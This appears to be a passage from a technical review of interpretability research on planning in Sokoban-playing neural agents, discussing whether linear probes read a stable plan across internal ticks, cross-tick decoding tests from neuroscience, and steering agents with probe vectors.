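| Continuous Thought Machine | correct routes | internal ticks | output and attention | attention follows the route from the start |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | correct routes | segments of low- and high-level updates | output and linear probes | most of the route forms almost at once |
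| Agent of Jensen and colleagues | reward | moves or imagined routes | imagined routes and action probabilities | more imagined routes lead to shorter paths |
| GPT-OSS-20B | general language model | written reasoning | nonlinear decoders | next move more readable, longer plans less so |

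## When a fixed probe reads better later, has the plan changed or the way it is stored?

A fixed probe can score higher at later ticks even if the plan has not improved. Bush and colleagues applied the same probe weights at all 15 ticks of their thinking-step experiment, and the rise in F1 could have three causes. The plan may have come closer to what the agent later does. The network may have held the same plan all along, but with a weaker signal at first. Or it may at first have stored the plan in a different direction of activation space, where a probe trained on later activations would miss it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know an agent's plan before it acts, because a better probe can recover the plan at early ticks only if the network has already formed it.

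### Three explanations for the same curve

Take a square that a box will leave either to the right or to the left. Let z(t) be the content of the plan for that square at tick t, with +1 for right and −1 for left. Let u(t) be the code, meaning the vector that carries this content in the activations. The activations on the square are then

g(t) = z(t) × u(t) + noise

A trained DRC contains no random noise, so "noise" here means everything else that the same channels carry, such as information about walls.

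Let w be the difference between the probe's vectors for RIGHT and LEFT. The probe predicts RIGHT if

w · g(t) = z(t) × (w · u(t)) + w · noise

is positive. The product w · u(t) is the length of w times the length of u(t) times the cosine of the angle between them. Researchers can't observe z(t), so they compare the prediction with the push that the agent eventually makes. Agreement can therefore rise because z(t) matches that push more often, because u(t) gets longer, or because u(t) turns towards w.

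An invented two-channel example shows that all three can produce the same curve. Let w be (1, 0), so the probe uses only the first channel, and let pushes to the left and right be equally common. The noise along any direction is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. If the signal along w has size m, between 0 and 1, the probe recovers the content in (1 + m)/2 of cases.

| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 |
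|---|---|---|---|
| Changing plan: code | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Changing plan: content matches the later push | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Strengthening signal: code | (0.2, 0) | (0.6, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Strengthening signal: content matches the later push | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Turning code: code | (0.2, 0.98) | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Turning code: content matches the later push | 100% | 100% | 100% |
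| Probe agrees with the later push, in all three cases | 60% | 80% | 100% |

With a changing plan, the probe recovers the content perfectly at tick 1, but the network still plans the wrong push on 40% of squares. With a turning code, the network has the right push on every square from the start, but most of the signal is in the second channel, which this probe ignores. A strengthening signal and a turning code produce the same values of w · g(t), so no analysis of the probe's output alone can tell them apart. They differ in the direction that the probe ignores.

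A real network could combine the three. A route might grow while its signal strengthens, and some squares might switch to a new code before others do.

### Testing each tick against every other

The remedy is a cross-tick test, in which researchers train a separate probe on each tick's activations and test every probe on every tick. In the example, ideal probes would score as follows:

| Probe trained on | Changing plan or strengthening signal, tested on ticks 1, 2 and 3 | Turning code, tested on ticks 1, 2 and 3 |
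|---|---|---|
| Tick 1 | 60%, 80%, 100% | 100%, 95%, 60% |
| Tick 2 | 60%, 80%, 100% | 95%, 100%, 80% |
| Tick 3 | 60%, 80%, 100% | 60%, 80%, 100% |

The bottom row, which is the kind of curve a fixed late probe produces, is the same for all the explanations. The other rows show when the code changes direction between ticks. A probe trained on tick 1 scores perfectly at tick 1, so the information is already there, but it scores badly at tick 3, where the information lies in another direction. Scores are therefore high on the diagonal, where the training and test ticks match, and lower away from it. If the direction stays the same, the score depends only on the test tick.

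A low score away from the diagonal does not by itself show that the code has changed, because the tick 3 probe scores 60% at tick 1 under every explanation. *Testing sensory evidence against mnemonic templates*, a study that decoded the orientation of visual stimuli from brain activity, used a stricter criterion, which requires the score for a pair of times to be lower than the diagonal scores for both times. The turning code meets this criterion because probes trained and tested at the same tick score 100% at both tick 1 and tick 3, while a changing plan fails it because no probe scores above 60% at tick 1.

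The table also shows that the test cannot distinguish a changing plan from a strengthening signal. How to tell them apart depends on why the weak signal is hard to read.

A plan may already be stored at an early tick, but with a signal too weak for the probe's threshold. Suppose a probe predicts RIGHT over NEVER when w · g exceeds 0.5, and a planned push has a signal of 0.3 at tick 1 and 1 at tick 3, with noise between −0.1 and 0.1. At tick 1 the probe finds no pushes, because squares with a planned push have values from 0.2 to 0.4. The other squares have values from −0.1 to 0.1, so lowering the threshold to 0.15 makes the probe perfect at that tick. No threshold would help if the plan did not yet contain the push, or if the code at tick 1 were at right angles to w, though in the second case a new direction would help.

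The probes that Bush and colleagues used have no separate threshold. All 160 weights multiply channel values, so shrinking all of a square's activations by the same factor would not change any prediction. However, if only the plan's part is weaker at first while other activity stays the same, that other activity acts as a threshold, and the probe can read better later even if the plan has not changed.

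The signal may instead be weak compared with the noise, as in the two-channel example, in which case refitting the threshold does not help. The size of the probe's output can still help distinguish a changing plan from a strengthening signal. If the plan changes, the average distance of w · g from zero is 1 at all three ticks, because the network encodes wrong pushes as strongly as right ones. If the signal strengthens, the average distance grows from 0.52 to 0.68 to 1. In a real network, this distance could also change for reasons unrelated to the plan, so it is weaker evidence than a refitted threshold that works.

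### Changing and stable codes in the brain

The cross-tick test comes from research on brain recordings, where the same ambiguity arises. A few neuroscience studies used it before King and Dehaene (2014) described it systematically as temporal generalization in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*. They trained a classifier on the recordings from each moment after a stimulus, tested it at every other moment and arranged the scores in a grid.

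In their simulations, a single pattern of activity that persists, a chain of different patterns, and a pattern that disappears and returns can all produce the same scores on the diagonal, which is the usual time course. In the full grid, however, the persistent pattern fills a square, the chain produces only a band along the diagonal, and the returning pattern adds patches away from the diagonal.

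Brain recordings contain both stable codes, which appear as squares, and changing codes, which appear as bands. In one experiment, people heard four identical sounds followed by a fifth that was either the same or different. Classifiers could tell the two cases apart from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after the last sound, but each classifier worked for only part of that period. A later response to rare melodies had one stable pattern. Similar tasks can produce different kinds of code, which is a reason not to assume either kind in an untested network.

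Two of the other simulated patterns would be relevant to Sokoban. In the first, a signal slowly gets stronger, which makes the grid slightly lopsided because a classifier trained on strong signals and tested on weak ones does better than the reverse. A probe trained on tick 1 might therefore do poorly at every tick because it learned its direction from weak signals. In the second, a change happens at a different moment in each trial, so averaging over trials spreads it across the grid. Sokoban plans settle sooner on some levels than on others, so an average over levels could hide a sharp change in how the plan is stored.

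King and Dehaene also warn against scoring such tests by accuracy, because a classifier used outside its training time may put every case in the same class. They prefer the area under the curve (AUC), which for two classes is the chance that a random example of one class gets a higher score than a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it does not change if all scores shift or shrink together. In the threshold example above, the F1 for RIGHT would be zero at tick 1 and the AUC would be 1. Reporting both would show whether a low F1 is merely a threshold problem.

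*Dynamic Coding for Cognitive Control in Prefrontal Cortex* (Stokes, Kusunoki and colleagues, 2013) describes a clear case of a changing code in monkeys. The animals had learned to pair three cues with three target pictures. The team recorded 627 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in flexible behaviour, while the monkeys saw a cue and waited for its target. A classifier trained on activity from 100 to 150 milliseconds after the cue could identify the cue only until about 200 milliseconds. After that it was no better than guessing, but classifiers trained at those later times could still identify the cue, so the information was still there in a different pattern. From about 400 milliseconds onwards, the pattern was much more stable and lasted into the waiting period.

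A stable code can also exist within changing activity. *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics* (Murray, Bernacchia and colleagues, 2016) examined two tasks in which monkeys had to remember a location or the frequency of a vibration for three seconds. The activity of the recorded neurons (645 in one task and 479 in the other) changed strongly during the wait. The researchers averaged this activity over time and looked for the directions in which it differed most between stimuli. Two directions were enough for the location and one for the frequency. Along these directions, the activity representing the stimulus stayed roughly the same while the rest changed.

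They then compared this fixed readout with one that they refitted for each moment. During most of the wait, both identified the stimulus about equally well. While the stimulus was present and shortly afterwards, the refitted readout did substantially better. Someone using only the fixed readout would have underestimated how much information the brain held at the start. A Sokoban probe trained on late ticks could lead to the same mistake at the first ticks, even if the plan also has a direction that never changes.

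Murray and colleagues point out that a changing code is awkward for the brain areas that receive it, because they would need different connection weights at different moments and a way to track time. But this does not rule out changing codes, which, according to *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding*, arise naturally when artificial networks learn to store information well. Recordings from monkeys confirmed a key prediction of the paper's theory. A network can thus benefit from taking in information in one form and keeping it in another.

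A code can also look more stable than it is. Some methods search for directions in which a code stays stable, and Murray and colleagues note that these can find apparent stability even in simulated networks whose representations keep changing. The same could happen if researchers trained one Sokoban probe on all ticks together. Its success would mean that one direction can be used to read the plan at every tick, but not that the network relies on that direction.

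### What the Sokoban probes were trained on

The Sokoban results are ambiguous on this question because both teams trained their probes mostly on settled plans. Bush and colleagues trained only on the last of the three ticks in each step of ordinary play. The agent's output layers also use only the last tick, so the network could store the plan in a different form during the first two without affecting its output, as long as it converted the plan back by the third.

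Of the 15 ticks in the thinking-step experiment, only ticks 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 are the last tick of a step. The probes were not trained on activations from the other ten ticks. Early steps were also scarce in the training sample, which held about 36 board positions per episode, so fewer than 3% came from the first step.

Comparing only the last tick of each of the five steps would remove part of the problem. If the network changed how it encoded the plan within each step and then changed it back, this would not affect scores at ticks 3 and 15, but a slower change over the first few steps still could. The comparison between training checkpoints would benefit from the same correction, because it measures the gain from tick 1, an unfamiliar kind of tick, to tick 15, a familiar one.

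Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of each episode out of their probe's training data so that unfinished plans would not distort it. As a result, the probe could not learn any encoding of the plan used only in those steps, yet they used it to measure how the plan develops at the start of an episode.

The two measures of plan length cannot separate a change in the plan from a change in how it is stored, because both depend on the probe's predictions. The decoded route would appear to grow if the signal for an already complete route slowly rose past the probe's threshold, first near the box and then further along. The same would happen if the route's code turned towards the probe's direction at different times on different squares.

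Neither team appears to have published a cross-tick matrix for a DRC, so this direct test of the three explanations is still missing. (The path channels that Taufeeque and colleagues identified are another kind of evidence about how the network stores its plan.)

The test would need little compute. Researchers could give the agent five thinking steps in a few thousand episodes, record the cell state after each of the 15 ticks, and train a small probe on each tick for every layer and concept. Testing each probe on every tick would give 225 scores per layer and concept. The 15 recordings from an episode share a board and labels, so they would all have to go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a probe trained on tick 8 could score well on tick 9 because it had already learned the answer for that board.

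Similar doubts apply to differences between layers. Bush and colleagues noticed that the plan decoded from one layer sometimes seems to contain mistakes when the plan decoded from another is correct. They suspect that the agent is briefly considering a variation of its plan. Alternatively, the layer may store part of the correct plan in a form that its probe reads poorly. A test between ticks within that layer would help decide between these explanations.

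### Early plans marked wrong

Even a perfect cross-tick matrix would be hard to interpret if its labels were wrong for early ticks. If the network forms an early plan and later drops it, a probe that reads that plan correctly is still marked wrong.

Thinking must often change the agent's moves. When Taufeeque and colleagues compared six thinking steps with none, about a third of medium levels differed in whether the agent solved them or in how many moves it needed. The agent's moves therefore changed on all of these levels, and probably on others too, because two different solutions can have the same length.

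The corridor levels are the clearest case. Bush and colleagues point out that the greedy path decoded after the third tick matches what the agent does when it gets no thinking steps. The path correctly describes the plan at tick 3 but wrongly predicts what the agent does after five thinking steps, and F1 measures only the accuracy of that prediction.

Training probes on early ticks with these labels makes the problem worse. Suppose the code never changes, but researchers use levels with a tempting wrong push, where the plan at tick 1 matches the later push on only 20% of squares. The best probe for tick 1 is then −w, which always predicts the opposite of what the network plans and scores 80%. At tick 3, when the plan is right, the same probe scores 0%. This is lower than both ticks' diagonal scores (80% and 100%), so the result meets the criterion for a changed code, although only the plan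 has changed. Brain researchers have also found classifiers that score below chance at times other than the one they were trained on. King and Dehaene say the activity pattern appears to reverse in these cases, and leave the cause open.

A better label for an early tick would be what the agent does if it has to act immediately. After each thinking step, researchers could copy the game and the network's state, then let one copy start moving while the other keeps thinking. The first copy's pushes would be the labels for that point. Each branch would need only one run, because Sokoban involves no chance and Bush and colleagues' trained agent always takes its highest-scoring action.

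The useful squares are those where the two copies push a box in different directions. If the early plan differed from the final one, the early reading should match the push made by the copy that acted at once. If the network already had its final plan and the probe could not read it properly, there would be no particular reason for the reading to match that push. Researchers could also train early-tick probes on the branch labels, so that the probes learn to read the current plan instead of predicting the plan that replaces it.

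Branch labels can also be wrong, because the copy that acts at once still runs three ticks before every further move, and its later pushes may follow a plan that did not exist at the branching point. The first push, if it comes within a few moves, is a much safer label than the twentieth. It is unclear how to branch in the middle of an environment step. Researchers could feed the state after tick 1 or 2 directly to the output layers, but in training those layers received only the state after tick 3. For ticks 1 and 2, it may be best to use the branch labels from the end of the same step and accept some error.

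### Probes that solve the puzzle themselves

A high score for an early-tick probe could also overstate how much of a plan the network has. The board contains everything needed to solve the level, and the network's activations contain information about the board from the first tick. A probe trained to predict the agent's later pushes might therefore compute likely pushes from the positions of boxes, walls and targets, in which case some of the planning would happen in the probe rather than in the network.

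King and Dehaene describe the same danger in decoding brain activity. The first visual area of the cortex already contains all the information needed to recognize a face, but in a tangled form, and a sufficiently powerful classifier could extract it there. They therefore recommend against very powerful nonlinear classifiers. The linear 1×1 probe is consistent with this advice.

It is not a complete safeguard, however. Each of the three layers spreads information by one square, so after a single tick the top layer's activations on a square depend nonlinearly on at least the 7×7 area around it. If a channel happens to respond to a box on one side of the square and a target on the other, the probe can use that channel to predict the push, even if the network has not yet planned anything.

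The baseline therefore needs input from as wide an area of the board as the activations draw on. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on 5×5 and 7×7 areas of both the cell state and the raw board. As with the 3×3 probes, the larger areas mainly helped the raw-board probes. But these comparisons again come from the last tick, when the network has had the most time. A comparison at tick 1 needs at least the 7×7 board probe as its baseline.

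That baseline is still linear, so it cannot combine features of the board as the network does. An untrained network with the same architecture would provide a nonlinear baseline. Its random filters also mix information from neighbouring squares, but it has never learned to plan. If a probe on its first tick did as well as a probe on the trained network's first tick, the trained network's score would be little evidence of a plan. Shuffling the labels between episodes can check for overfitting, but it would not detect a probe that solves part of the puzzle from the board, because that probe would also fail on shuffled labels.

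Branch labels offer the most specific check. On a level where the agent would act greedily now but correctly after more thought, a probe that reads the current plan should predict the greedy push, while one that works out the solution from the board should tend to predict the correct push. Researchers would have to train the probe on the agent's final behaviour, because a probe trained on branch labels could also learn to predict greedy pushes from the board.

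A probe trained on the last tick cannot adapt to early activations. This makes it less likely to find a solution in them that the network has not computed, but it may also miss a plan that the network stores differently at that stage. Its score at tick 1 is therefore likely to underestimate how much of the plan is present, while the score of a probe trained on tick 1 may overestimate it. Judging the size of the underestimate requires both scores.

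## Can one fixed direction stand for a planned move at every tick?

For the next push of a box, one fixed direction is good enough to read the plan at different ticks and to change it. But the best-understood network uses some channels for pushes due within about ten steps and others for later pushes, and a probe's vector blends the two. The agent's very next action is a harder case, because at least one channel that helps choose it changes its meaning within an environment step.

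### Why the direction could stay the same

A DRC applies the same filters at every tick. If a channel marks a planned push at tick 1, the same filters process that channel at tick 2, so a code that works at one tick also works at the next.

Shared weights make a stable code convenient but do not guarantee one. Suppose that each pass through the network turns the direction u that carries the plan:

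u(n+1) = R u(n), where R is a rotation by 120 degrees

R is fixed, but u points in a different direction at each of the three ticks in an environment step. It returns to its starting direction after three ticks, so u would have the same direction in all the training data of a probe trained only on last ticks. At tick 1, u would be at 120 degrees to the probe's direction. The cosine of that angle is −0.5, so the probe would tend to output LEFT when the network plans RIGHT.

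The plans that Bush and colleagues drew rule out such a large rotation for box routes in their agent. They decoded some of these plans after every tick, and the arrows already form sensible routes before the last tick of a step. A smaller rotation is still possible. At 45 degrees, for example, a probe would pick up 71% of the signal, and its arrows could still form a connected route.

In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed, the weights show how a plan can stay in the same channels. This happens mainly because the filters write the plan again at each tick and the path channels strengthen themselves. The network hardly relies on an LSTM's ability to preserve content by leaving its memory unchanged. When the team replaced the forget gate with its average value at the first tick of every step, performance fell by only 2.7%. Training has therefore produced a fairly stable code,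 even though the architecture would allow a changing one.

### Steering the agent with one vector per class

If a probe's vector stands for a planned move, adding that vector to the agent's activations should change the plan. Bush and colleagues tested this on levels where the agent can choose between a short and a long route. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk to the boxes and targets by either route. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

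The team tried to make the agent take the long route in 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. They added the probe's vector for NEVER to each square of the short route at every environment step. They also added the vector for one direction, either on the first square of the agent's long path or on the box's starting square, until the agent had made that move. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the team repeated the test with random vectors of similar length.

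| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors do better than the random vectors in every layer. For boxes, the difference is clearest in layer 3, where random vectors hardly ever work. Random vectors succeed surprisingly often with the agent's route, but their success rate varies so much that the standard deviation across the five sets is larger than the average in two of the three layers. Some random vectors may work because they disrupt the network's activity along the short route, leaving only the long one.

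When Bush and colleagues left out the NEVER vectors and added only direction vectors, success fell in both types of level, but much more for the agent's route than for the box's. They suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares. Much of the high success rate in Agent-Shortcut levels therefore comes from marking squares as unused, so that rate is weaker evidence that a single vector can stand for a move in a particular direction.

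An added vector that is too small leaves the plan unchanged, and one that is too large pushes the activations outside their usual range. Adding vectors on more squares of the long route helps when the vectors are small and hurts when they are large.

Steering with these class vectors also adds a part that all five share, which has no effect on the probe's predictions. The probe's starting weights and training method determine this part, so it could have made the steering results erratic. But five separately trained probes gave almost the same success rates, with standard deviations of 2.4 percentage points or less.

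Successful steering does not show that the vector works at every tick. In the earlier experiment on levels with a blocked corridor, the team added the vectors at all three ticks of each step until the agent moved the box. Steering could have succeeded even if only one of the three additions had any effect. Adding the vector at tick 1, 2 or 3 alone would test whether it works at each tick.

A direction that is easy to read is not always the best for steering. In the DRC(9,1), the probes read box routes slightly better from layer 8 than from layer 6, but steering the box works much better in layer 6. Bush and colleagues suspect that several layers represent the box plan while only one can change it. They also had to multiply the probe vectors by four before steering worked in this agent.

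On harder levels, the amount added has to vary even if the direction does not. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a rule that raises a probe's logit to a chosen value α:

new activations = old activations + w × max(0, α − w · g) / |w|²

where g stands for the old activations and w for the class vector. With α = 30, a square with a logit of 25 gets an addition that raises it by 5, while a square with a logit of −5 gets one that raises it by 35. They also set the logits of the other classes to zero. The team reports that it needed this method to see effects on standard hard levels, where adding the vector once at its original length was not enough.

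### Separate channels for near and distant moves

The best evidence against a single code comes from the path channels in the longer-trained DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well each channel separates squares with a future move from squares without it, at different lead times. The channels they call short-term have a high AUC for moves up to about 10 steps ahead, while the long-term channels have a high AUC for later moves, up to the end of the episode.

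The team's channel list gives the following counts for boxes.

| Direction of push | Short-term channels | Long-term channels | Layers with long-term channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Down | 3 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Left | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 4 | 2 | 2 and 3 |

Two kinds of channel are useful because two boxes may have to cross the same square. Suppose the agent will first push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. The network keeps the later push in a long-term channel, where it does not interfere with the earlier one. After the agent makes the first push, the later one also appears in a short-term channel.

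The team traced this transfer mainly to the input gate of one short-term channel for pushes down. While the push to the right is still due, the short-term right channel sends a strong negative signal that keeps this gate almost closed, so little of the long-term down channel's signal gets through. After the agent pushes the first box, the next observation shows the agent and the box in new positions. The encoder's filters respond with a signal that erases the completed move from the short-term right channel. The gate then opens and lets the long-term down channel's signal through.

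An invented example shows how sharp the change can be. In it, the gate's input is 2 times the long-term down activity minus 6 times the short-term right activity, the new content and the output gate are both 0.8, and the memory starts at zero.

| | Before the push right | After the push right |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term right channel | 1 | 0 |
| Long-term down channel | 1 | 1 |
| Input to the gate | −4 | 2 |
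| Input gate | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Output of the short-term down channel | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The long-term channel holds the same value throughout. The planned push is still down, but the activations now encode it in two channels instead of one.

After the first push, the long-term activity falls for down, left and right, but not for up. The notes on individual channels are consistent with this. The long-term channel for pushes up stays active after the short-term ones have started, whereas one of the long-term channels for pushes down fades as others take over. A probe that relied on long-term channels would therefore gradually stop detecting some approaching pushes but not others.

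Some channels mix direction and lead time more awkwardly. For example, channel 13 of layer 3 is positive for future pushes to the left and negative for distant pushes to the right. The negative signal fades 5 to 10 moves before the push. A probe for RIGHT could use this signal to detect distant pushes but would need other channels for closer ones.

### How one vector can cover both codes

A linear probe can read both the long-term and short-term channels. If a planned push down activates either down channel, a vector with positive weights on both can detect it. The box probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 does cover both ranges, since it predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. A probe can therefore succeed with one direction without revealing that the network uses two.

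The blend weakens the probe's signal relative to the noise. For example, if two channels have equal, independent noise and a probe vector of length 1 weights them equally, each weight is 0.71. A push that activates only one channel then gives the probe 71% of that channel's signal, while the noise stays as large as in a single channel. A separate probe for each code would avoid this loss.

Squares with two planned pushes are harder still. The correct label is the next push, so in the example where the agent plans to push right first and down later, RIGHT needs the highest logit. Equal weights on the long-term and short-term channels would give RIGHT and DOWN the same logit, so the probe has to give the short-term channels more weight, say 1 against 0.6. RIGHT then wins by 0.4. But on a square where the only planned push is distant, that push's logit is just 0.6. If the logit for NEVER is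 0.5, the distant push wins by only 0.1, and a little noise could remove it from the decoded plan. Distant parts of a route would then look less certain than they are.

The blended vector is less precise for changing a plan than for reading one. In this example, adding the DOWN vector raises the short-term channel by 1 and the long-term channel by 0.6, which marks the push as due both soon and later. To change only the later part of a plan, a researcher would need a vector for long-term channels alone.

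Taufeeque and colleagues found both kinds of channel in all five networks they examined, but traced the transfer between the two kinds only in the original network. Nobody seems to have looked for the same division in the agent that Bush and colleagues trained, so it is unclear how much the probes used on that agent blend the two.

### A channel that changes its meaning between ticks

Long-term and short-term channels differ in how far ahead the moves they represent are. The channels that select the next action also differ by tick. Taufeeque and colleagues used activity at the middle tick to identify the four channels that mark the next move on the agent's square. Four other channels spread this move across the board at the last tick, just before the output layers use it.

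Channel 27 of layer 3, in this last group, is strongly active across the whole board at the last tick if the next action is left. At the first tick, it marks the agent's position, which helps the network pick out the move planned for that square. A probe trained on the last tick to detect "the next action is left" would naturally use this channel, so it would partly respond to the agent's position if applied to the first tick.

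In this case, the same direction clearly stands for different things at different ticks, even though the weights never change. This is possible because the network's other channels are in different states at different ticks. The network receives a new observation at the first tick and has processed it by the last.

The automatic search scored path channels only at the last tick, so a high published AUC does not show that a channel has the same meaning at ticks 1 and 2. The team's notes describe one channel for pushes down and left as noisy at the start and slower to settle than other channels for pushes down. A probe that gave this channel a large weight would be less accurate at early ticks, even if the rest of the plan had already formed.

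### Are probe directions only predictive?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes find a representation that predicts behaviour but does not cause it. In their view, a probe gives weight both to the path channels and to channels that merely correlate with them. They compared the two approaches by trying to change which action the agent took.

| What the experimenters changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
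| Channels that spread the next action | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

For boxes, the difference is small, and the uncertainty ranges overlap (±2.1 points for the channels and ±2.5 for the probe). The tests may also have differed in difficulty, because the probe was tested on hard levels, while the channel paper uses medium levels unless it states otherwise. A direction that changes the agent's action in more than four out of five cases is clearly causal in the ordinary sense.

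The box probe's 82.5% is a best-case figure, however. At each position, the experimenters tried all three other directions and counted a success if the agent followed any of them without creating an obvious dead end. When they scored each direction separately, the box probe succeeded in 49.3% of cases and the agent probe in 7.1%. The channel tests also count a success if any alternative works, so the figures in the table are comparable, but they overstate how reliably an experimenter can impose a particular move. Some failures on the stricter measure may not be due to the vector, since the agent seems to resist pushes that would trap a box, and activity on other squares still supports the original route.

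The argument is stronger for the agent's own moves, where the channels do more than twice as well as the probe. The channels still score only 53.2%, which Taufeeque and colleagues explain by the fact that agent channels affect behaviour only when the agent is not pushing a box. They did not exclude the steps when it was pushing one. Including those steps lowers both methods' scores on the agent's moves, so it cannot by itself explain the gap between them.

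A probe can work less well for changing a plan than for reading one, because an edit along its direction can also change channels that don't drive the agent's moves. Under the editing rule given earlier, a channel with weight w(j) receives a share w(j)² / |w|² of the total change in the logit. Suppose a probe has a weight of 0.6 on a channel that drives the agent's moves and 0.8 on one that is only correlated with it. The first channel then gets 36% of the change, and the second gets the other 64%, which has no useful effect. The logit reaches its target, but the plan may hardly change.

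A probe may also weight a channel only to cancel noise. If one channel carries the plan plus a signal from nearby walls, and another carries the wall signal alone, the probe reads the plan best by subtracting the second from the first. Adding the probe's weight vector to the activations would strengthen the plan but also change what the network has stored about walls.

Position also causes a problem, separate from ticks. The team measured that 16 of the 20 box channels are offset from the board by one square, sometimes diagonally, so a probe that reads a single square gets values from these channels that refer to a neighbouring square. An edit based on channel labels can correct for this offset, but a single-square probe vector cannot. Part of the channels' advantage may therefore come from editing the correct squares, so the gap doesn't measure how much the plan's direction changes.

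The 2024 paper by the same team called the box probe strongly causal, so "predictive, not causal" is too strong a description of it. A fairer reading is that a probe's vector overlaps with the directions the network uses, a lot for boxes and much less for the agent's path.

### Networks whose weights change with depth

The DRC's shared weights give it a reason to keep one code, which a network with different weights at each stage lacks. Bush and colleagues' ResNet agent is a useful comparison because it learned the same game from reward. Each of its 24 blocks does the following:

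output = ReLU(input + F(input))

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and F is a pair of convolutional layers with separate weights in each block. Since each block adds to what it receives, some content can stay in the same channels from one block to the next. But each block can also move content to whichever channels the next block's weights use.

The team fitted a new probe to every block, but the probes' scores still fall after about block 10 for boxes and block 16 for the agent. A change of direction alone would not explain this drop, because each probe could learn its own block's direction. The plan must become harder to read linearly from one square, perhaps because later blocks spread it across the board or keep only what is needed for the next action. These results do not show whether the direction changes between blocks. Finding out would require testing a probe fitted to one block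 on a different block.

Steering the ResNet worked very well at the first block, although probes read the plan better from later blocks. Bush and colleagues think this may be because the agent forms a first plan there and then refines it, so an early change can influence everything that follows. In later blocks, steering the agent's route worked better than steering the box's, which fits the order in which the two plans become readable. As in the DRC(9,1), the steering vectors had to be four times their original length.

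Researchers studying language models met a similar problem earlier, because a model's layers may represent the same information differently. The logit lens passes activations from an intermediate layer straight to the model's output layer to see which word the model would choose at that point. This assumes that every layer represents information the way the final layer does. The tuned lens, from 2023, drops this assumption and trains a separate translation for each layer. Training a separate probe for each tick would do the same for a recurrent agent, though the probes should differ less from one another because the agent uses the same weights at every tick.

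Even a DRC needs some such translation between its three layers, because they have different weights. Nothing suggests that a vector from layer 1 would work in layer 3. The proposal that one direction might be enough applies only to repeated passes through the same layer.

### When a network has to move its code

A fixed direction is impossible in some tasks, such as one where a recurrent network has to repeat each input after a set delay. *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) studies this task. According to Du and Chung's summary, the paper explains how the representation of an input changes over time until the input is forgotten. Linear networks forget gradually and nonlinear ones abruptly. Because capacity is limited, a network that remembers more features has to remember them for less time.

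The linear case shows why the code has to move. Let h be the network's state, x the input, u the direction in which an input enters and W the weights:

h(t+1) = W h(t) + u x(t)

After k further steps, the input's contribution is Wᵏ u x(t), so it lies along Wᵏ u instead of u. If W did not change the direction, inputs of all ages would add up along one line, and the network could not separate the input it has to output now from the one it has to output next. With two units, W could rotate the state by 90 degrees at each step. The newest input and the one before it would then be at right angles and easy to separate. But the input from two steps back would lie on the same line as the newest one, pointing the opposite way, and the two would interfere unless the older one had faded.

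This demand is milder in Sokoban. The network has to represent that a push is planned on a square, and it has to represent the order only if two pushes are planned there. Separate short-term and long-term channels can do this with two codes instead of a new one at each step. Most squares have at most one push, so order doesn't matter for them, which may explain why a fixed direction works better in Sokoban than it could in the delay task.

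Indirect evidence also suggests that directions may shift in language models during long tasks. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) examined language-model agents that carried out research, coding and table tasks over several turns. For two versions of the Qwen3-30B model, they compared each layer's update with the activations it was added to. By the fifth turn, the updates switched more often between reinforcing those activations and opposing them, especially in the middle and deep layers. Cui and Luo interpret the opposing updates as corrections.

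However, a correction can leave the direction of the activations unchanged. An update that points exactly against them only makes them shorter, while one at right angles and half as long rotates them by 27 degrees, although it neither reinforces nor opposes them. Cui and Luo also measured the activations as a whole, not the direction of any concept, and a concept could keep its direction while the rest of the activations changed. Their results suggest that a probe trained on early turns should be tested again on later ones, but not that it would fail.

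### Which planned moves one direction can cover

A fixed direction is most likely to stand for the next push of a box while the agent waits on an unchanged board. No pushes happen during thinking steps, so a completed push cannot open the gate for a later one. The network also receives no information that the experimenters will make it wait, so it should encode a push two moves away as equally close at ticks 3 and 15, even though the wait adds several steps to the push's true lead time at the start. The switch between long-term and short-term channels is therefore less likely to account for much of the rise in F1 over the 15 ticks.

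The switch could still explain some of the rise in F1. The gate opens whenever the conflicting activity disappears, for any reason. If the network drops a bad route during a thinking step, a push held in a long-term channel can move into a short-term one, where a probe may read it more easily. F1 would then rise partly because the plan improved and partly because an old piece of it became easier to read.

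In ordinary play, the same vector covers pushes that are forty moves away and pushes that are about to happen. This works well enough for a map of arrows, but it doesn't show when the agent will make a push. Two probes, one trained on pushes up to 10 steps ahead and one on later pushes, would match the channels better. If their vectors were nearly the same in another agent, that agent would probably not have the division that Taufeeque and colleagues found.

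The evidence is less certain for the agent's own path. One vector per direction steers the path very well in Bush and colleagues' hand-built levels, where the NEVER vectors also help, but poorly on the standard levels that Taufeeque and colleagues used. The levels, agents and methods all differed, and any of these differences could be the cause. For the next action, a separate probe for each tick is safer, because a channel that identifies the action at the last tick can show the agent's position at the first tick.

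## How far can a plan read early be trusted to predict what the agent does?

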